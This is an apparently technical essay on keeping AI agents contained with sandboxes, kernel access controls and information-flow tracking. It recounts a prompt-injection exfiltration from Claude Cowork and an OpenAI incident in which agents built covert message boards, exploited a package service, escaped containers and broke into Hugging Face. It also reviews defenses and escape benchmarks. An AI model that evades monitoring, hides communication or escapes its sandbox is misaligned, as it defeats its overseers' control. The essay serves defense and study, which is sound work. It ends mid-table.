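Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the user's chosen workspace folder and the .claude settings folder from the user's computer. Its egress allowlist, the list of outside destinations it may contact, has to include Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it.

An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could steal files from Cowork through a permitted network destination. The attack began with a malicious document in the user's workspace, which contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account. The proxy that controls Cowork's network access allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

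Anthropic writes that the sandbox worked perfectly, and elsewhere in the same article calls the proxy the piece that failed. Both can be true because the proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was much broader than anyone had intended. Anthropic's engineers used to think of an allowlist entry as naming a permitted destination, but now think of it as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function it can reach there. Cowork needed to send requests for its own user, but the entry also let it upload files to any Anthropic account if somebody supplied the key.

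Anthropic already kept the user's credentials out of the virtual machine, but this did not help because the attacker supplied a different key.

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a second proxy that examines requests to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent, since these could offer a way around the restrictions.

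Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. A request's origin is visible only inside the virtual machine. But an agent that became root there might be able to interfere with the proxy's check. According to Anthropic, two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would survive such a takeover, while the other four depend on that kernel.

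An SELinux or AppArmor rule could not have made the same fix, because the stolen files and the user's legitimate requests went to the same address on the same port, and only a key inside the encrypted message distinguished them. Kernel rules could still stop the agent from bypassing the proxy that reads the message.

### OpenAI's package service

The second case was far more serious and lasted longer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents worked in separate containers during training and testing. OpenAI controlled each container's network access separately, and many had no direct connection to the internet. Because agents often needed software packages, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, and let them download from it.

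On May 8, 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The network rules blocked Google Drive, so the agent could not do the task as written, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent kept looking for another way and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. It failed, but it left a file on the service.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory asking for it. From May 13, other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for Artifactory, which let them write these messages without breaking into anything.

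By May 26, agents had also used information from the message board to help find a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around the same time. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Their heavy use made the service unavailable late on July 4.

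OpenAI took the compromised service offline the next day. It then removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on July 7.

These measures held for about a day. On July 8, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They also found a different way to leave messages on the rebuilt service. Over time they developed a more organized system, with categories, direct messages and a way to settle conflicts between agents.

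On July 9, an agent that had gained root in the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went out through Artifactory, because the controls stopped the agent's own connections but not those Artifactory made for it. Lampson's rule about calling other programs was meant to prevent this.

Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks. Between July 10 and July 13, they broke into the company using credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet and flaws in its own systems. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, agents also used a kernel flaw to take over a machine beneath Artifactory. OpenAI received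 an alert about unusual activity the same day, connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, and announced the connection on July 21. During the cleanup, OpenAI staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

OpenAI mentions containers, network controls, credentials and, among its later improvements, virtual machines. It does not say that SELinux, AppArmor, seccomp or any other form of mandatory access control was in force. The incident therefore doesn't show that those mechanisms failed or that kernel rules don't contain agents.

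SELinux around the agents' containers might not have prevented the incident, because the tasks needed packages and any workable policy would have let the agents contact Artifactory. A strict policy around Artifactory might have done more. A package service needs to contact the sources of its packages, and a rule limiting it to those could have blocked the first outside page that agents reached on July 8, a public bug tracker. But this is speculation, since OpenAI has described the system only in part and the agents were good at finding another route when one closed.

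Some of the pressure on the agents came from ExploitGym's unsolved tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to participate on the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. An ordinary program that can't open a file usually reports an error and stops. These agents responded to a refusal by exploring whatever they could still reach, so each refusal made the security of the remaining channels more important.

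Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Events give that view some support, because the agents got through the controls almost immediately after OpenAI improved them in early July. However, the service that supplied the agents' software also remained a possible route to the internet until OpenAI removed it from the environment after July 20.

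### Agents in separate sandboxes

Each of these agents had its own container, yet they exchanged tools, credentials and advice. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) argues that separately sandboxed agents can still influence one another. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, normally avoids writing about AI, and his essay mostly tries to judge between other people's arguments.

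On July 10, during the OpenAI incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board, where agents in later tests could pick them up. An agent that read the post gained access that nobody had given it. Its sandbox rules had not changed, but the credentials let it do more within them.

SELinux's categories prevent one container from opening another's files, but they apply only to objects on the machine where the kernel runs. If two containers are both allowed to connect to a package service on another machine, the kernel permits both connections, and the service has to control access to the files that the agents leave there.

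Unlike a compiler or most other software, an agent might also follow bad advice in a message, because it treats what it reads as information about what to do. OpenAI says the causes of the incident included impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Green adds that OpenAI's alignment researchers have found evidence that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, which are planted instructions that get each agent to pass them on to others. Green knew of no case outside research.

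Agents can also share a channel that belongs to someone other than the company running them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention that OpenAI's agents also used an old wiki website to communicate despite restrictions on doing so. In September 2026, according to Green, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach a remote chatbot. Most policies that permit any network access also permit DNS lookups, since programs need them to find the hosts they are allowed to contact. An administrator who lists the permitted destinations may not think of DNS as a destination.

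It is hard to say how many such channels remain in a typical system. A file server, a job queue, a shared cache and a code repository can all hold a message if agents are allowed to write to them. Removing every channel would stop agents from cooperating when their users want them to, and OpenAI trains its models to work together through a tool it provides. OpenAI thinks this training may have led the agents to collaborate through other services.

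### Smaller permissions

People who favor fixed rules can reasonably reply that the permitted channels in both cases were much wider than the work required, and that an administrator can narrow them.

Agents need to download packages, for example, but they rarely need to upload any. If they could read from the package service but not write to it, they would find it hard to use for passing messages. Giving each task its own copy of the service would also keep agents on different tasks from communicating through it. If the copy contained a fixed set of packages and had no internet connection of its own, taking it over would not bring the agent any closer to internet access. However, somebody has to choose the packages in advance, and a task will sometimes fail because they forgot one.

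OpenAI no longer lets high-risk workloads reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a cached service for specific purposes. It now requires their code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still use.

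The same approach works for files and databases. Claude Cowork can open a folder with read-only access, with read and write access, or with read and write access but no permission to delete. An agent that summarizes contracts needs only read access. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Read-only access prevents the agent from deleting a customer table, but it doesn't keep the data secret.

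An agent can also be given credentials with fewer rights, or none at all. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token that has fewer rights and lasts for one session. If something goes wrong, Anthropic can cancel the token without locking the user out. An agent that steals the token gets much less access than the user's password would give it, but it can still misuse whatever the token permits during the session. The protection therefore depends on how few rights the token carries.

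Most of this narrowing happens outside the kernel, in proxies and services that can read a request and identify whose account it concerns. The kernel then has to ensure that the agent can reach the outside world only through them. This is simpler than judging every action, and a fixed rule can do it well, but it makes each proxy and service part of the barrier. Artifactory was part of the barrier at OpenAI, although it had been installed to deliver packages.

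## Rules that take account of what the agent has already read

Ana needs a rule that makes the kernel refuse outside connections from any process that has read her cloud keys. SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock can't easily express this rule because they decide on each operation separately. The rule depends on what the process has already read, but it is still intent-blind because it doesn't depend on why the process read it.

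### From classified documents to labeled files

The idea comes from the military's handling of paper documents. An official with a Secret clearance may read Secret documents and anything less sensitive, and information moves down to a lower level only when an authorized person declassifies it. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began putting computer security on a mathematical footing, and the model that bears their names has two rules:

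- **No read up.** A process may not read data above its own level.
- **No write down.** A process may not write data to a lower level.

The first rule restates the existing practice for paper documents. The second was new, and Anderson, Stajano and Lee, in *Security Policies*, trace it to a fear of malicious code. (This is Ross Anderson, not the author of the 1972 Air Force report.) Someone without a clearance might leave a program where an administrator with a Secret clearance would run it. The program could then read secret files and copy them into an unclassified file for its author to collect. The second rule blocks the copy, whether the program is malicious or just has a bug. It would also block the copy if an agent attempted it after following a planted instruction.

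A label consists of a level and a set of categories. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. A process may read a file only if the process's label dominates the file's, and may write to it only if the file's label dominates the process's.

If Ana gave the agent a fixed label high enough to read her keys, it could never use the internet. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) also allows labels that change with an object's contents. With such labels, an agent could start with network access and lose it only after reading something sensitive. Denning criticized most access controls for checking immediate access but ignoring where the information can go next. Controlling where it goes is called information-flow control.

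In Denning's model, a result computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. If each transfer obeys the rules, so does any sequence of transfers. Preventing leaks therefore doesn't require a list of every dangerous sequence of actions, which partly answers the objection that nobody can write such a list.

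Suppose Ana's key file has the label "private", and the only rule is that private data may not leave the machine:

1. One of the agent's commands reads the keys, so its process becomes private.
2. The process writes a deployment script in the project directory, and the script becomes private.
3. The next morning, a packaging tool reads the script and becomes private too.
4. The tool tries to contact a package site, and the kernel refuses.

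If the script contained the keys, the rule has stopped a theft that ordinary SELinux or AppArmor rules would have missed, because they don't track copied data. If it contained only a server name, the rule has blocked harmless work. The kernel can't distinguish these cases because it tracks which processes have used which files, not what they copied.

### Recording which processes touched which files

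Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe how to keep the necessary record. Their monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that loads small, automatically checked programs into the kernel and runs them when certain events occur. It starts by marking the agent's process, and the mark spreads in four ways:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
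- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

The mark is attached to the file, not its name, so it survives renaming. In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain in every run. Langfuse, which records what an agent application reports about itself, did not trace the chain past the file because the monitoring script wasn't part of that application.

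Agent-Warden's marks disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes when the kernel is short of memory. It also misses files that a program maps into its memory instead of reading in the usual way. It keeps records but doesn't block anything.

### A contract for each sensitive file

ContractWarden, by several of the same researchers, uses similar tracking to refuse requests. A person declares which files and directories are sensitive, and a contract assigns each of them one of three settings. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no_egress" permits local access but then cuts the process off from the network. A language model may suggest the settings, but a person has to confirm them. Ana would choose "no_egress" for her keys.

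The launcher pauses the agent's process until the kernel has the contract, so no untrusted code can run before then. From then on, each process and file has a state with two parts. *L* is a row of up to 64 bits that records which tasks have influenced the process or file, and *E* is a single bit that records whether it has lost network access. When a process in state (*L*₁, *E*₁) reads a file in state (*L*₂, *E*₂), its new state is (*L*₁ ∨ *L*₂, *E*₁ ∨ *E*₂), where ∨ keeps every bit that was set in either. Set bits are therefore never cleared, even when the process starts a different program. They also spread through pipes, which pass one program's output to another, and through local sockets.

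ContractWarden checks network access when a process creates a socket, when it connects and when it sends data. Without the last check, an agent could open a connection, then read the keys and send them over that connection.

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 behaviors, 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the right result. In one test, a process read a restricted file and passed data to a second process through a pipe, and the kernel then refused the second process network access. Some tests checked that permitted work still succeeded, such as using the network after reading a public file. But the tests used scripted programs making known requests, with no agent looking for a way around the rules, and the researchers chose the behaviors to match their own design. They didn't measure how often ContractWarden would refuse harmless work in practice.

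ContractWarden added 12 to 13 percent to the running time of programs that did little except open, read and close files in a virtual machine, and 36 to 62 percent on a physical one. The slowdown should be proportionally smaller for agents, which spend much of their time waiting for a language model.

### Rules about the order of events

Some rules about history don't involve secrets. For example, a project may tell its agent to run the tests before committing code (recording a new version). *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 software projects had written for agents. About 16 percent of the policies in those files depended on the order of events or on where data came from, and 81 percent of the projects had at least one such policy.

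ActPlane turns these instructions into kernel checks. In a project written in Go, for example, one rule has the kernel kill the committing process if the agent tries to commit when the tests haven't passed since the last change to a source file. ActPlane also labels processes, files and network addresses, and spreads the labels much as ContractWarden does. A rule can "notify" the agent, "block" an operation before it happens, or "kill" the process just afterward.

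Rules that an operator loads before the agent starts are binding, and the agent can't weaken them. The agent can add rules for itself, but Zheng and colleagues regard those only as an aid for an agent that is trying to comply. Only the operator's rules could serve as a backstop.

In the first main test, a language model produced five short work sessions for each of 38 rules. Of these sessions, 114 violated the rule and 76 complied. Some violations happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking file. ActPlane correctly handled 86 of the violations and wrongly intervened in 18 of the compliant sessions. Three systems that checked the agent's tool calls each correctly handled 38 to 44 violations and wrongly intervened in 24 to 28 compliant sessions.

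A session counted as a success only if the agent learned of the violation and could correct itself, and a warning alone could count as a wrong intervention. For a backstop, detecting violations matters more, and ActPlane detected 77 percent of them. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrong interventions. After a model revised the rules that had missed violations, the detection rate rose to 95 percent, but the model had information about what each rule missed, which an operator wouldn't have in advance.

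The second test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks that call for something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Without protection, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74 percent, using rules that a language model had written from the task descriptions alone. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that the unprotected agent had handled safely. The descriptions often named the file or command to restrict, so ordinary access rules might have stopped some of the same actions. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much tracking the agent's history helped.

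With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9 percent, and its overhead stayed below 8.4 percent even during a Linux kernel compile with 100 rules. No rule was triggered in these measurements. Cui and colleagues tested ActPlane on their own file-reading programs and measured overheads of 33 to 61 percent in a virtual machine and 137 to 179 percent on a physical one. Much of the difference probably comes from the workload, so an overhead figure isn't very informative unless the workload is reported with it.

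### Following information between tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies mandatory access control to an agent's tool calls. A tool is a function that the agent can call by name, such as one that sends an email. The paper's system, SEAgent, labels each tool by properties such as whether it returns personal data, whether its output comes from an unverified source, and how sensitive its actions are. Agents and databases get simpler labels.

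As the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each transfer of information. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against policies written in a format based on SELinux's. One policy blocks an email, regardless of its content, if the graph has a path from a tool that returned highly sensitive personal data to the email tool.

The graph can include several agents. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent from an unverified source asked a trusted agent to unlock the user's front door. The trusted agent had permission to use the lock, so a rule about that agent alone would have allowed the call. SEAgent blocked the call because the path to the lock began with the unverified agent.

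No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two standard tests of prompt injection. On AgentDojo, attacks against an unprotected agent succeeded 39 percent of the time. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary work, SEAgent refused none of the tasks that used one or two tools and two of those that used three or more, or about 5 percent. In both cases, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labeling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such refusals, but doing so would let instructions planted in an article reach the same tools.

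On a second benchmark of ordinary work, where groups of agents handled travel and mortgage requests, the policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. SEAgent's memory component was slower. With it, the average time for a short API-Bank task rose from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6 seconds.

Two of the paper's assumptions limit how far these results apply to a backstop. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its permissions only when an outsider's input prompts it to, so they don't consider an agent that misbehaves on its own. SEAgent also allows any action that no policy covers, the reverse of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

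### What is visible at each layer

Like a filter on commands, a system at the tool-call layer cannot check the requests a script makes once it starts, because only the kernel receives them. In ActPlane's tests, the three systems at the tool-call layer caught almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking file.

The kernel has the opposite weakness, because it has little information about what a request means to the service that receives it. Some of ActPlane's 28 misses on OpenAgentSafety were uploads or database changes inside another service. At the tool-call layer, such a database change might appear as a call to "delete_record" with the customer's name, and a rule could refer to both. Tool-call rules therefore suit an agent that has a fixed set of functions and no shell. Coding agents usually have a shell, so tool-call rules can't be their last barrier.

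The tool-call layer can also keep information from the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that do this, CaMeL and FIDES, as extensions of classical information-flow control. In both, the planning model can handle a tool's output as a named variable without reading it. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). FIDES lets the planning model read the output, but the model's context then takes on the output's label, which limits what the agent can do afterward. ContractWarden and ActPlane label the whole process, so they can't distinguish what the model has read from what the program around it is only storing.

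The figures in the table come from different tests, so they don't rank the three systems.

| | ContractWarden | ActPlane | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Contact between processes and restricted files | Labels on processes, files and addresses, and the order of events | Transfers between users, agents, tools and databases |
| Where it enforces | Kernel | Kernel | Tool calls |
| What it was tested on | 19 scripted behaviors, 570 runs | 190 work sessions and 361 safety tasks | Two prompt injection benchmarks and two of ordinary work |
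| Harmful actions | Blocked all in the scripted tests | Noticed 77% of violations; stopped 74% of unsafe tasks | Blocked all attacks |
| Harmless work affected | Not measured | 18 of 76 compliant sessions; 16% of safe tasks | 0 to 5% of tasks |
| Overhead | 12 to 62% on file operations | 1.9 to 8.4% | 3 to 6 milliseconds for policy checks |

### When the label reaches everything

Labels that only accumulate tend to spread until they restrict most of the work. A 1969 scheme had this problem because it raised a file's label to match the most sensitive material its reader had open. If someone writing a secret report checked a spelling in a shared dictionary, the dictionary became secret, and people with lower clearances could no longer use it.

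The modern name for this is label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in groups of agents that pass information to one another, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Arranging the agents well, using more of them, and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them each reduced this share. The best arrangements linked agents directly, so that information didn't pass through others, but they also had the most links to monitor. Even the ideal arrangement for each task left many calls under a sensitive label.

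Gregory and colleagues did not use language models, and a real policy would refuse only some of the labeled calls. Their result still follows from how labels combine. If a task needs both the sensitive data and the restricted action, no arrangement of agents can separate the two.

This problem is particularly awkward for a coding agent, because the program running the agent has to send each command's output to the language model. Suppose the model is on another company's servers, ContractWarden tracks the program running the agent, and a command has read a no_egress file. If the command's output reaches the program through a pipe, the program inherits the restriction. It could then no longer contact the model, and the agent would stop. ContractWarden can't make an exception for the model's address, because Cui and colleagues left lists of permitted destinations out of their design.

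SEAgent limits the spread by clearing its graph and the agent's context after each request. Otherwise, a web search in one request could make a later, innocent request for a photo look like an attack. When a new request depends on earlier work, a language model selects the relevant items, and SEAgent restores them with their history.

### Who may remove a label

The usual remedy is a controlled exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a specific release of sensitive information, from endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose. Ana's agent needs declassification to deploy anything, because it must sign in to her cloud account with her keys.

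In the Bell-LaPadula model, this decision belongs to an authorized person, whom Anderson and colleagues call a trusted subject. The agent can't have that role, because it could then release whatever it liked. The three systems handle the matter differently:

- ContractWarden has no way for a running task to lift a restriction. Cui and colleagues say that a trusted mechanism should do it, such as independent authorization or a verified program that transforms the data.
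- In ActPlane, the author of a rule can clear its labels, and an agent can't clear those it inherits from a higher authority. Zheng and colleagues also write that starting a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels, which is hard to reconcile with their rule that labels pass to new processes.
- SEAgent can ask the user, who may permit an action once or permit the same pattern permanently.

Asking the user brings back the problem Anthropic had with approval prompts, which people nearly always accepted. A permanent exception reduces the number of questions, but it also covers later requests that fit the same pattern and have a worse purpose. If a language model decides, the barrier is no longer intent-blind. A fixed program that removes the secret parts of a file would keep the barrier intent-blind, but somebody has to know in advance which parts are secret. *The Attack and Defense Landscape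 of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for relaxing labels among the things the field still lacks.

### Channels that carry no label

A label can follow information only through objects the system tracks. Denning set aside covert channels, and Zheng and colleagues exclude side channels as well. ContractWarden doesn't protect undeclared files and doesn't cover every way that programs on one machine can communicate.

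It also excludes what Denning called implicit flows, in which information passes without anyone copying it. Denning's example is a program that sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero. Someone who knows that *b* started at another value can learn whether *a* was zero by looking at *b*, even if the program left *b* unchanged. Similarly, an agent that has read a confidential takeover offer could create an empty file if the company plans to accept and do nothing if it doesn't. A missing file has no label, but anyone who knows the arrangement can tell from its absence that the company doesn't plan to accept.

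ContractWarden's labels also stay on one machine. An agent that is still allowed to use the network can leave a note on a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did on their package service, and the note will have no label when an agent on another machine downloads it.

ContractWarden and ActPlane also rely on the kernel being secure. They keep their labels and rules in kernel memory, so an agent that took control of the kernel could erase them.

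## Whether the kernel holds against a capable agent

SELinux, AppArmor, Landlock and seccomp run inside the kernel they protect, so a program that gains control of the kernel can change their labels, filters and policies. For instance, it could give itself a new SELinux label or put the whole machine into permissive mode.

Root access alone doesn't give an agent control of the kernel, since SELinux can restrict even a root process. Once an agent controls the kernel, the policy no longer restricts it.

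The access control rules apply until an agent exploits a kernel flaw, and they can help prevent that by keeping flawed code out of the agent's reach. Whether the kernel holds therefore depends on how many flaws the agent can still reach under a policy that lets it work, and on whether administrators fix those flaws before an agent exploits them.

### A flaw that got past SELinux

In July 2026, Linux distributors were fixing CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the kernel's networking code that had been there since version 6.1, released in December 2022. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), someone with ordinary access inside a container could use the flaw to escape to the host, bypass SELinux and become root.

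Red Hat released its first fix on July 2. By July 14, it had fixed every affected product and established that the flaw was limited to version 10 of its Linux distribution. Its container platform, OpenShift, runs on version 9 and was not affected.

On July 19, during the Hugging Face incident, agents at OpenAI noticed that the kernel of their host machine had this flaw. OpenAI reports that the agents retrieved a published exploit and adapted it to the machine. They used it to escape a container belonging to the package service, Artifactory, and gain root on the host. From there they moved into connected systems.

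The agents used a flaw that would have let them defeat SELinux on an unpatched Red Hat system. They used it 17 days after Red Hat began releasing fixes. OpenAI hasn't said which Linux distribution the machine ran or whether SELinux was on, so it isn't known whether the agents defeated SELinux in this case. The flaw and an exploit for it were already public, so the agents didn't have to discover either, and a prompt update would have stopped this attack.

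Red Hat's workaround for administrators who couldn't update at once was to turn off user namespaces on the whole machine. Red Hat warned that this would break containers that run without administrator rights and "certain application sandboxes".

The workaround would probably break the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex, because they use bubblewrap, which normally needs user namespaces. If an administrator applied the workaround on Ana's machine, Claude Code's sandbox would fail to start, and by default commands would run unsandboxed. Ana's kernel would be safer from this one flaw, but her agent could read her cloud keys and connect to any host, with only approval prompts to stop it. A sandbox built only from Landlock and seccomp would keep working, since neither needs user namespaces.

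A narrower rule would avoid most of this trouble. It would let bubblewrap create the namespaces it needs but stop commands inside the sandbox from creating more. Ubuntu's AppArmor policy does roughly this once an administrator adds the bubblewrap exemption Anthropic recommends.

Neither version is certain to be enough. Red Hat says an attacker must be able to create network namespaces, which ordinary users can do through user namespaces. However, the researchers who disclosed the flaw listed user namespaces as a requirement only for a closely related flaw in the IPv4 code, CVE-2026-53366. Red Hat also says the workaround reduces exposure but doesn't fix the bug.

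### Flaws in AppArmor's own code

A mandatory control also adds code to the kernel, and that code can have flaws. In March 2026 the security company Qualys disclosed nine flaws in AppArmor. Abbasi traces them back to 2017 in *CrackArmor*. They let an ordinary user load, replace or remove AppArmor profiles, and some also let the user become root, break out of a container or crash the machine.

For about nine years, a user who knew of these flaws could change AppArmor's supposedly mandatory rules, so AppArmor failed Anderson's condition that the checker be tamper-proof. AppArmor also gave attackers some routes to root that don't exist on a machine without it.

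Qualys counted more than 12.6 million business systems with AppArmor on by default. The count doesn't show how many of them attackers reached, and Qualys benefits from a large number because it sells software for finding unpatched machines. The kernel's developers confirmed the flaws by writing eleven patches for them and giving each an identifier.

Abbasi argues that the errors lie in AppArmor's code, not in the idea of mandatory access control. That is a fair defense of the idea, since SELinux enforces mandatory rules with different code and didn't share these flaws. But administrators have to rely on a particular implementation, and the same disclosure shows how long repairing one can take. Qualys and the developers needed several months to agree on fixes, partly because of repeated reviews and slow communication.

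The flaws let users get around Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces, the same kind of restriction that Red Hat recommended four months later as protection against CVE-2026-53362. An agent could therefore have removed the AppArmor protection that an administrator relied on to keep risky kernel code out of reach.

### Three escapes from a virtual machine

Qualys held back its exploit code to give administrators time to patch. Withholding the code gives them less time if a model can write the exploit itself. Trail of Bits tested this in August 2026 with GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The model had to read a file outside an ordinary virtual machine. The host ran Debian 12, an older release that still gets security updates.

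After about an hour, the model attacked a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel, using an exploit it had built itself because none was public. The attack crashed the host instead of giving the model control, but the tester counted it as an escape because it would probably have succeeded with a little more work.

The tester then installed Debian's latest kernel. The model escaped again by combining two flaws in a library that gives virtual machines their network connection. The library's developers had fixed both, but Debian 12 didn't have the fixes, and one of the flaws had never received a public identifier.

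For the third attempt, the tester rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code and left out every feature he didn't need. The model found three flaws that nobody had reported. It combined them with a fourth, which developers had fixed without realizing that it affected security, so the fix hadn't reached Debian's kernel. The model worked for about 12 hours with very little guidance, while the tester mainly restarted the machine when it froze.

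AppArmor stopped one attack along the way. The model found that the host was running a print service with a known flaw that Debian 12 hadn't patched. It tried to exploit the flaw, but AppArmor's restrictions kept it from finishing. Supporters of mandatory access control hope for this kind of result, where the rules hold even though the software is unpatched. But AppArmor didn't protect the host, because the model gave up on the print service and looked elsewhere.

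The test has several limits:

- It used one machine, with an older Linux release that lacked some published fixes.
- The tester had switched off the processor's protections against certain hardware attacks. The model tried to exploit this but found the results too unreliable.
- The agent started outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, because the tester expected crashes. He accepted the risk of cheating, since he could check the final exploit for it.
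- The model's instructions were to escape, and nobody was trying to detect or stop it.

The first limit makes the test less informative about well-maintained servers, though many people run agents on machines like this one. The limit matters less for the third escape, which relied mostly on flaws that had no fix at the time.

### Containers with planted weaknesses

*SandboxEscapeBench*, a test by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measures the same ability more systematically. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put a model in a container inside a virtual machine and asked it to read a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. The researchers planted a weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four of these weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers,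 eight are in the software that runs containers or in that software's settings, and six are in the kernel or in how it separates containers.

In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task. GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent. Both did well at exploiting common configuration mistakes that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. On tasks of medium difficulty, both succeeded 40 percent of the time, and no model solved any of the hardest tasks. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

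Within two months, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once in every task. It had up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, 40 times the original limit, so the model alone doesn't account for the improvement. The benchmark can no longer measure how much better later models are.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the model's own exploit crashed the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would end the agent's access and probably alert somebody. But a crash protects the data only if whoever restarts the machine first investigates what happened.

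Telling Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness a task contained roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, but the same hint helped GPT-5 little. A public security notice gives an agent much the same information, which makes the period between a notice and a patch more dangerous.

These results don't show how likely an agent is to escape from a well-run container. Every task had a known weakness, the model had root inside the container in most tasks, and nobody was monitoring it. A careful administrator would have removed many of the weaknesses by correcting a setting or installing an update. But people do miss such fixes, and the models found four ways out that the researchers hadn't intended, including default login details that someone had left in place.

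### How much of the kernel a filter closes off

A seccomp filter can reduce the number of flaws an agent can reach, and several researchers have tried to measure by how much. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test, though it is now old. Of 88 published exploits that worked on ordinary Linux, 50 still worked inside containers with Docker's default settings.

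The 37 exploits that gave an attacker extra privileges are more relevant, because they can disable a container's protections altogether. The container stopped 26 of them, or 70 percent, but the other 11 broke out and gained root. Lin and colleagues found that seccomp, mandatory access control and limits on root's powers did more to stop these attacks than namespaces did. They also found that the mechanisms could undermine one another. For instance, a strict seccomp filter may stop working if the container has too many of root's powers.

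Against a persistent attacker, the 11 exploits that worked matter more than the 70 percent (26 of 37) that failed. That failure rate would be a good result against an attacker who tries only one exploit, but OpenAI's agents adapted their exploit to the machine, and the model in the Trail of Bits test kept trying different flaws for hours. However, Docker's default filter allowed more than 300 system calls, and a stricter one might have stopped more of the attacks.

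Later researchers have built tools that fit the filter to the program. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes one that removed 62 percent of unnecessary system calls across 193 container images. Another project scored containers by how far their system calls expose the kernel to known exploits, and runtimes designed for security scored 4.2 to 7.5 times better than the default ones. Both results concern the amount of exposed code, which only roughly indicates how many attacks will succeed.

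In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. They installed each with its default settings on the same physical machine and checked which of 14 kernel features used in past exploits were reachable from inside. They also counted the flaws published in the previous two years that could let code escape each product's isolation software.

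| Product | How it isolates code | System calls the filter allows | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Published escape flaws in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 84 | 5 | 0 |
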